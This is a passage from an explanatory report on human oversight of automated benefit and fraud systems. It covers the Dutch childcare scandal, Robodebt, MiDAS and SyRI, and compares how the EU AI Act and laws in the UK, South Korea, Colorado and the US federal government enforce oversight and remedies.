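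The study shows that people affected by a process can still rely on strangers' guesses even when an official assessment is public. It can't show that the sorting system treated anyone unfairly. People who post about visas on Reddit aren't typical of all applicants, and some of their frustration may be with slow offices or strict rules rather than the system. The point about waiting would apply to the cleaner too, since an assessment that considered only whether the final decision was correct would leave out the weeks in which he couldn't pay his rent.

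### Keeping assessments from becoming paperwork

As critics often object, impact assessments can become form-filling. The official who completes the form usually wants the project to go ahead, and finding a serious risk means more work or a delay. Questions with fixed answers make the forms quick to complete and easy to compare, but leave little room for problems nobody anticipated. Reformers usually propose publishing the assessments, consulting the people affected, and having outsiders review the work.

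Publication lets journalists, charities and rival experts find what the department missed, and officials may take more care if they expect critics to read the result. These benefits depend on what the department publishes. Canada released an early version of its register of federal AI systems in November 2025 to gather feedback (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that the register describes what the systems do but leaves out much of the human judgement, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run them. They call the likely result "visibility without contestability".

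Of the systems in the register, 86% were for internal use, and a tool that sorts a department's own documents may not need an appeal route. For a benefits system, though, the entry could list which decisions the system affects, who can overrule it and where to complain. The EU database has a similar weakness, because how useful the summary of a rights assessment is depends on what the welfare office puts in it.

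Consultation would probably have helped the cleaner more than publication. Anyone who advises low-paid tenants could have told the office that wages often arrive late, and the office could have tested the system on such cases before launch. But an office can invite a charity to comment after signing the contract, without changing the design. A record of each objection and the office's answer would at least show when this happens. Charities also need money and time to take part, and those that work most closely with poor claimants often have little of either.

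Outside review can correct for officials' wish to see their own project succeed. Canada's guide asks reviewers to check the department's answers against the evidence, confirm the impact level and assess how well the system treats different groups. If they find a discrepancy, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers need relevant expertise and must declare conflicts of interest, and the guide warns departments against reviewing each other's work as a favour.

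However, the reviewers can't veto a launch. The department chooses them and may pay them, and their report goes to the senior official responsible for the programme. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, but the guide only encourages it to publish its response. The AI Act doesn't require outside review of a rights assessment. The market surveillance authority receives the results and could examine them closely, but the Act doesn't require it to do so for every assessment.

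There is not yet strong evidence that impact assessment, notice or remedy protects rights. A convincing study of impact assessment would compare projects with and without one, and count how often the assessment led an office to redesign or drop a system and how many wrong decisions followed. The number of completed forms would not show whether assessments changed any systems or reduced wrong decisions.

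Assessments also have to cover what happens after launch. Canada's 2024 draft would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. At the cleaner's welfare office, that would mean recording why his appeal succeeded, adding late wages to the rights assessment, and searching for other claimants who received two months' pay at once. Some of them may have lost their benefit without knowing they could appeal.

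## Public systems in which human review failed to protect people

The cleaner and his caseworker are invented, but governments have wrongly taken money from real people on a far larger scale. Four systems for detecting fraud or overpaid benefits are well documented in public inquiries, judgments and audits. Two were Dutch, one was Australian and one was run by the state of Michigan. Inquiries and lawsuits take years, so all four systems are older than today's language models, and some only applied fixed rules.

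### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for those on low incomes, and later reclaims any excess. In 2013 the tax authorities, who ran the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Its developers had compared past applications that proved correct with those that proved incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and it adjusted itself over time. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. When the model flagged an application as high-risk, the parents' payments stopped and a civil servant reviewed the file.

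A person therefore decided whether to label each of these parents a fraudster. These reviewers had plenty of authority but lacked information, because the model gave them no reasons for its scores. The rules were also harsh. If a parent had forgotten to sign the childcare contract, the authorities could reclaim the full benefit. If a supposed fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them a financial reason to find it.

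Amnesty International concluded that using citizenship in the score amounted to racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, which left them without an effective remedy. Some lost their homes. In September 2026, the Dutch government's progress letter *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) was still reporting on measures for young people whom the authorities had taken from affected families and placed in care.

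The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the scandal became widely known the next year. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each. These figures don't measure the model's error rate, because strict laws and officials' own decisions also caused much of the harm.

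The recovery operation provides good evidence of what makes a review work. Officials first checked each parent's case quickly, then assessed it more fully. The fuller assessment identified about 14,740 victims whom the quick check had missed, roughly a third of the total. The ministry explains that the fuller assessment allowed more time and information, and gave parents more room to tell their own story.

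Many parents are still waiting for compensation for additional losses. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026. The responsible minister said it needed to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027, 14 years after the model came into use. In October, the Dutch government's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026) confirmed that this target was at risk.

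### Robodebt in Australia

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office records income for the whole year. From July 2015, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the two by spreading annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would average her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, making it look as if she had earned that much while on benefits, and the government would bill her for the supposed overpayment.

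Before Robodebt, staff would normally have looked into the mismatch, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the woman had to prove that she owed nothing, sometimes with years-old payslips. If she couldn't, or never saw the letter, her averaged income could be used to calculate the debt. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* attributes the difference from earlier data-matching to the lack of human oversight. Staff still answered the phones and handled objections, but only after the claimant had received a demand.

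Australia's Robodebt scheme took money from people without a legal basis and reversed the burden of proof. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, reports the official inquiry's finding that the scheme's results were inaccurate and its income calculations broke the Social Security Act. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

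According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Robodebt continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department didn't take these cases to a higher level, where a public ruling might have forced it to change the scheme. The Royal Commission also heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission criticised two of the watchdogs, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

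The Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid in November 2019, after the government conceded the case. The prime minister apologised the following June, and a new government set up a royal commission in 2022. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's report, which called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

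Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020, five years after the scheme began, the victims reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. A separate investigation found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct, SBS reported.

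### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. It did this from October 2013 to August 2015 and also searched six years of old claims. One of its methods had much the same flaw as Robodebt. It spread three months' wages evenly across the weeks, so someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked in March too.

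Michigan later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Large fines followed automatically. The state seized wages and tax refunds "without due process", in the words of the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In 2016 the state auditor found that the agency hadn't properly notified the accused in 2014, so many of them couldn't appeal in time.

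Lawsuits and the auditor's reports exposed the failure, and a member of Congress called for a full review. Several error rates have circulated since then, because the auditor and the agency counted different cases:

- The auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this exaggerates the error rate.
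- The agency's first review found that 93% of the findings it checked were wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that this rate applied to findings no human had reviewed.
- By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases from a batch of 28,000 and reversed 47.5% of them (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). It had averaged wages in 72% of the cases it reversed.
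- The completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

These totals combine findings made with and without staff involvement, so they don't show whether the findings were more accurate when staff took part.

The agency began refunding US$20.8 million in 2017, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that claimants could also recover damages. The state then settled for another US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began accusing people. Not everyone wrongly accused was eligible, because the settlement covered only people who first lost money after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022).

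### SyRI, the system a court stopped

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. According to The Hague District Court (2020), a processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records through a secret risk model. The model added points for each risk indicator and flagged anyone whose total exceeded a threshold.

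Analysts at a government inspectorate then looked at the flagged people under their real names, removed false positives and decided whom to report. Other authorities could use a risk report for up to 20 months, but not as the sole basis for enforcement, so at least two people had to handle a flagged case before any penalty. On paper, this was far more human review than Robodebt or MiDAS provided.

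The claimants were civil society organisations, a trade union and two writers. They argued that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief in which, according to ASIL, he warned of threats to the rights of "the poorest in society". The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. They didn't have to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report existed.

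The government refused to disclose the model in case people changed their behaviour to avoid detection. It assured the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but the court had no way to verify this. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but there was a risk that it linked people to fraud because of poverty or an immigrant background. Nobody outside the government could check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

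The judges considered the analysts' check for false positives insufficient because the way they made the final selection wasn't public and the people concerned weren't told about it. They did not rule on whether the check satisfied Article 22 of the GDPR. A genuine review can therefore still fail to protect rights if nobody outside the organisation can test it.

On 5 February 2020, six years after the SyRI legislation came into force, the court declared that the legislation's central provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal. The judgment awarded no compensation and contains no count of people wrongly flagged.

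### Why simple software is still relevant to AI

The AI Act would probably not cover Robodebt or MiDAS, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Only the childcare model learned from data and adjusted itself. The court accepted that SyRI did not use machine learning, although the law allowed it.

Officials did not know the reasons for a score, claimants had to disprove an accusation they didn't understand, and penalties took effect before anyone had heard their side. These failures had little to do with how sophisticated the software was, and an organisation could repeat them with a much better model. Averaging income was also an unusually easy mistake to find, since one set of payslips could reveal it. Officials still let it continue for years, so they seem unlikely to catch subtler errors in a model that nobody fully understands.

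Robodebt and MiDAS mostly lacked a reviewer at the point where one could have prevented harm, so they are poor evidence of how often an attentive reviewer would miss a mistake. The experiments with recruiters and radiologists are more useful for that.

Rotterdam's welfare scoring system, a machine-learning model, was closer to modern AI. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found through an experiment that it systematically directed suspicion at vulnerable groups. For people it flagged, small paperwork errors had led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. In May 2026, according to a headline in NL Times, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

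### What made it possible to stop a system

The SyRI claimants challenged the legislation behind the system, so one judgment could end it for everyone. Australian claimants who won at the tribunal had only their own debts corrected, and the department could treat each case it lost as an exception. Dutch law also let organisations sue to protect other people's rights, which helped because someone who didn't know that SyRI had flagged them could hardly have brought the case alone.

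The courts and agencies also treated missing information differently. In the SyRI case, the court held the government's secrecy against it, because the government had to justify interfering with private life. In the childcare scandal, official silence harmed the parents, who couldn't correct an error that nobody would identify.

Money probably mattered too, because ending Robodebt or the childcare scheme meant giving up expected income. Robodebt was a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments, according to the record of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and the childcare authorities had to cover their fraud detection costs. SyRI was much smaller, with five projects launched after 2015, so the government had less to lose.

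Michigan's agency stopped its automated findings after 22 months, and from August 2015 only trained staff could decide that someone had committed fraud. But this did not by itself cancel debts or return wages, and the people already accused had to wait two more years for the agency to finish reviewing their cases.

The SyRI judgment struck down one set of rules but did not stop other Dutch agencies from profiling people. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes a discriminatory algorithm used by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* raises a reasonable question about how much the Dutch court victories have changed.

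### Would officials have done better without the software?

Officials also make mistakes and discriminate when no algorithm is involved. In the childcare scandal, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, civil servants investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality. They found these applicants by searching a database, without any risk score. Some officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

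Caseworkers in the recovery operation, who assess each parent's history, have also made mistakes. By the end of 2025 the authorities had received 19,903 objections to the operation's decisions, and they fully or partly upheld 37% of those they ruled on. People who object are more likely than others to have a real grievance, but this is still a lot of mistakes for an operation meant to correct earlier ones.

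So replacing software with officials could leave people no better off. But an official who misunderstands irregular wages harms the people whose files that official handles, while a faulty formula can harm hundreds of thousands before anyone changes it. The damage from a single formula can, however, be easier to repair. Australia could identify the debts that relied on averaging and refund them together, while the Dutch authorities have had to reconstruct what different officials did to each family, year by year.

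A trial like the bank's could test this by comparing officials alone, the software alone and the two together, but it would have to include people whom nobody suspected. An agency that investigates only the people its software selects can't find out what fraud the software missed or whom officials would have wrongly accused instead. In the trial, each of the three could select 200 claims from the same random sample of 10,000. Investigators would examine all of these, along with 200 chosen at random, without knowing how each claim had been chosen. Nobody would lose a benefit until the investigation was over.

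The agency would also need to measure how long each wrong accusation lasted, because one that an official corrects in a week does much less harm than one that stands for ten years.

Michigan could make a rougher comparison from its existing records, since it switched from automated findings to staff decisions in August 2015. If appeals overturned far fewer accusations after that, it would suggest the staff did better. But the agency also stopped using averaged wages as proof of fraud, so some of the improvement would come from the better rule rather than from the staff.

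## Who can enforce the duties, and when they apply

The people who fought Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI relied on general law about benefits, due process and privacy, because their legislatures had passed no law on AI. Several governments now have rules on AI, though some of the most important duties don't apply yet. The table shows the position in early December 2026. Its last column covers only claims under the rule itself, and a person may have other claims, for instance under discrimination law.

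| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | Supervisor | Cost of a breach | Can an affected person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight | Providers make high-risk systems possible to oversee; deployers assign competent overseers | 2 December 2027 for listed systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No right to compensation; consumer bodies can bring collective actions |
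| EU AI Act, impact assessment | Public bodies and some companies assess effects on rights before first use | 2 December 2027 | As above | Mostly left to each member state | As above |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No significant solely automated decision without a justification | 2018 | Data protection authorities | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards for significant solely automated decisions | 5 February 2026 | ICO | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
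| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of high-impact AI arrange human oversight and protect users | 22 January 2026, with fines on hold for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, for a few breaches | Not under the Act |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice, reasons, correction of data and human review | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | Up to US$20,000 per violation | No |
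| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies test, assess and oversee their own high-impact AI | April 2026 | The agencies themselves and the White House budget office | The agency must stop using the system | Not under the memorandum |

### The EU's new dates

Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a plan to simplify EU digital law. The uses affected include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

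The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the rules for systems on the Annex III list, including the bank's scoring software and the supermarket's CV tool, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the rules to start earlier if supporting standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so the rules should now start whether or not the standards are ready.

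Sources disagree about when the two institutions adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. That can't be right, because the final text reproduced by the Council of the EU (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

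For some systems the delay has no end date. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a system counts as already on the market if its first unit was on the market by then. If a software company sells one copy of a scoring system in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, and the banks that buy them are exempt from those duties too.

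Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The welfare office that stopped the cleaner's housing benefit in 2028 might have had two more years before it needed a rights assessment, if its system was an older model. Many private systems will lose their exemption sooner, because developers often retrain and replace AI models. Regulators and courts will have to decide how large an update counts as a significant change in design.

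The regulation also altered some rules that bear on oversight:

- Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26's stricter demand for competent overseers remains.
- An equality body that wants documents about a system now asks the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. The body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.
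- A provider that registers a listed system as exempt no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds.

The last change makes it harder for outsiders to question an exemption. Parliament and the Council moved faster on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. The same regulation bans these systems, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### The missing standard on human oversight

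A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that translates a law's requirements into specifications. Providers don't have to follow one, but if a provider does, and the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal, regulators must presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities. A weak standard on oversight could therefore hinder enforcement, because an inspector who found clerks approving everything the system recommended would first have to show why following the standard wasn't enough.

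The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), issued on 23 June 2025, listed ten areas, including human oversight, and set a new deadline of 31 August, only ten weeks later. They missed that as well. (Slides that the standards committee presented in September, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), put the new deadline in August 2026, which doesn't match the decision.)

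According to the slides, work on the standards is slow because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, participants from more than 20 countries have to agree on them, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) adds difficulties that come from the technology, including its dependence on data and the way the same system can behave differently from one run to the next. A test of oversight is also harder to repeat consistently than a test of a brake, because it has to include a person, and people get tired or learn what the test looks like.

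In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that if national members approve a draft at the public enquiry stage, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but the bodies may publish a first version that still has a serious gap an organisation found during the enquiry.

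The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a guide to quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was listed in the Official Journal on 14 October, about three months after the standards bodies adopted it. No other standard on the Commission's list had been listed in the Journal by then.

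The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN (2026) published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Even if the draft did well in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC must publish the final text and the Commission must check it against the Act before anyone can rely on the presumption. That could all happen before December 2027, but the record so far is not encouraging.

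The Commission asked for standards with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. For oversight, a useful criterion might be that a trained reviewer can find and correct a set share of planted errors within a set time, without overturning too many correct results. A requirement to have an oversight procedure would be much easier to verify, but meeting it would show very little about whether the reviewer can catch errors.

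### Was the delay justified?

Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons: standards, guidance and many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late, and applying the rules anyway would have raised costs and led countries to interpret them differently. A small software company might have paid for an override function and an audit in 2026, then paid again when the standard required something else. Companies with large legal departments could bear that more easily.

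Missing standards are a reasonable argument for delaying technical requirements such as accuracy and cybersecurity, but a weaker one for delaying oversight. A provider doesn't need a standard to see that a clerk must be able to enter a different result, and the Act lets it show compliance in other ways. Missing standards are also a poor reason to postpone deployers' duties. The Commission's request for standards covers the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15, as well as quality management and conformity assessment. It doesn't cover Article 26, which requires the bank to give its clerk training and authority, or Article 27, which requires it to assess the effects on people's rights. Any case for delaying those two articles has to rest on late guidance, the missing assessment template and the lack of supervisors.

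Opponents of the delay can also argue that it leaves a rejected job applicant with no enforceable right under the AI Act, until December 2027, to a recruiter who can override the software. Article 22 of the GDPR still helps if the decision was solely automated, but it doesn't require anyone to build a system that people can oversee. Older systems stay exempt until their design changes, so the 16-month delay also exempts systems released during those months. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that slower competitors saved, which gives all of them a reason to wait next time.

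Some critics think the delay didn't go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", so that the EU has only postponed the problem. Raposo would presumably cut the demands, while defenders of the Act would have kept the original date, but both can agree that postponing a duty doesn't make it clearer. The delay will have been worthwhile if regulators and standards bodies use it to settle what effective oversight means. If the oversight standard is still a draft in autumn 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement.

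### What the fines cover

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices
- €15 million or 3% for breaching the duties listed in paragraph 4
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small one. The 2026 regulation extended the lower maximum for the second and third levels to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. For breaching a listed duty, a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a software company with a turnover of €4 million could pay up to €120,000.

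Failures of oversight fall under the second level of fines. Paragraph 4 covers providers' duties under Article 16, which include meeting Article 14, and deployers' duties under Article 26. A company that built a system without an override could be fined, and so could a bank that assigned an untrained clerk to oversee it.

The impact assessment under Article 27 is not on the list, even after the 2026 regulation added some duties under Article 25, which concerns companies along the supply chain. A bank that skips its assessment can still be penalised, because paragraph 1 requires every member state to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. But the penalty depends on national law, so it could be a heavy fine in one country and a warning in another. Under the GDPR, by contrast, skipping a compulsory data protection impact assessment can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of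 worldwide turnover in any member state.

The one exception is the Commission's AI Office, which can fine the operators it supervises up to €15 million or 3% for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". It supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, it would supervise a recruitment agent sold by the developer of the underlying language model, while a national authority would supervise one that a small firm built on somebody else's model. The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group, and it doesn't cover banks' systems that financial regulators supervise, so it will rarely be able to punish a missing assessment.

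Where the AI Office is in charge, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give it access to a system and explain it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months, even if it decides not to act.

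Article 99 lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the welfare office might pay nothing and receive only an order to comply. A sensible argument for this is that any fine would come out of public money. However, the largest penalties in the Act may then never apply to the kind of organisation that ran the childcare benefit scheme.

### Whether people in the EU can sue

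The AI Act doesn't give affected people a right to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make ordinary claims for damages easier. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the company's breach of a duty caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

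Many claimants in earlier scandals failed because they couldn't show what had happened inside the system, and both measures would have helped with that problem. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses had complained that the proposal would add another layer of rules. Supporters replied that without it, 27 national laws on fault would apply to the same software.

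The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products sold after that date. Someone injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a refused loan or a stopped benefit, so the woman who wanted the car loan could not claim under it.

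She has some indirect routes. The GDPR lets her sue the bank for compensation if its breach of the regulation caused her damage. Recognised consumer organisations can also enforce the AI Act through collective actions, so one could ask a court to stop a breach that harms many borrowers. Nobody has yet tested how well this works for duties such as effective oversight.

Her right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because that article was not postponed. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If a bank refuses to explain a decision before then, a claimant might still argue that the right applies, but the bank would probably win.

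### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general law on AI. Its rules on automated decisions come from data protection law, and the Information Commissioner's Office can enforce them with large fines. A person can also sue for compensation under that law, bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, or rely on the Human Rights Act 1998 if a public authority was responsible.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found this "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress. The committee's inquiry lasted more than a year and drew on ten evidence sessions and over 70 written submissions. The cases it heard about included systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary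 action without reasonable cause.

In the UK, the woman who wanted the car loan would find enforcement split among several bodies. The ICO would deal with the use of her data and the Financial Conduct Authority with the bank's general conduct. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law but takes up few individual cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service could look at her complaint against the bank, but not one against the company that wrote the software.

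That last gap concerns the committee because it thinks the law gives powerful developers far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less knowledge and money, and they are less able to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent harm. In the bank's case, the software company might be responsible for a score that penalises parental leave, and the bank for giving its clerk ten seconds per file.

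The committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new AI regulator. The bill would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. The report also discusses prior approval for high-risk activities and due diligence duties. Prior approval would go further than the EU's rights assessment.

A new regulator would have to compete with AI companies for technical experts, and people might still not know whether to go to it or to the ICO. A stronger and better-funded ICO might help the loan applicant sooner. But the ICO's powers depend on personal data being involved, and it can't easily deal with how a developer designs and tests a system before selling it.

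The government has preferred to let existing regulators apply existing law in their own fields. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such law existed when the committee reported. The committee found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps against some risks, especially to national security. Ministers normally answer a committee's report within two months, in this case by mid-November, but no reply seems to have appeared by early December, so the bill and the regulator remain proposals.

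### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is one of the first general AI laws to impose a duty of human oversight in practice. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, loan screening and public services. Companies that develop these systems or use them to offer services must manage risks, prepare explanations, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures.

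The Ministry of Science and ICT can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a breach. It can impose fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) when a company fails to tell users about its AI, when a foreign company doesn't appoint a required local representative, or when a company disobeys the ministry's order. The ministry can therefore fine a company for providing no human oversight only after ordering it to correct the breach and finding that it has ignored the order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

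The largest possible fine, 30 million won, is not much more than a full-time worker in South Korea earns in a year on the minimum wage. A lender could nearly cover it by saving the salary of one reviewer. A large company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a ministry order to stop using a system.

The Act's duty to assess effects on people's fundamental rights is weaker still, because companies only have to make an effort to do it. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been through such an assessment, which gives companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to carry one out. The Act gives people affected by an AI system no special right to sue, but South Korea's data protection law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation.

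### Colorado and the US federal government

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and most deployers to carry out impact assessments. Companies objected to the cost. The legislature moved the starting date from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had applied, it passed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

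The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the tool's role, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a meaningful human review as far as commercially reasonable. For someone like the loan applicant, this may be the more useful half of the original law, since she would learn why she was refused and could have her parental leave taken into account. But the law no longer requires companies to look for discrimination, and an applicant won't be able to detect it from her own file alone.

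Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Someone refused a loan can report the bank but can't sue it under this statute, so enforcement depends heavily on how many cases the attorney general's staff can handle. The federal government may also interfere. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's original law by name in the order.

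The federal government's rules for its own agencies look stricter on paper. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that supervises agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. Its title refers to speeding up the use of AI through "innovation, governance, and public trust". The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and since April 2026 they have been supposed to stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements.

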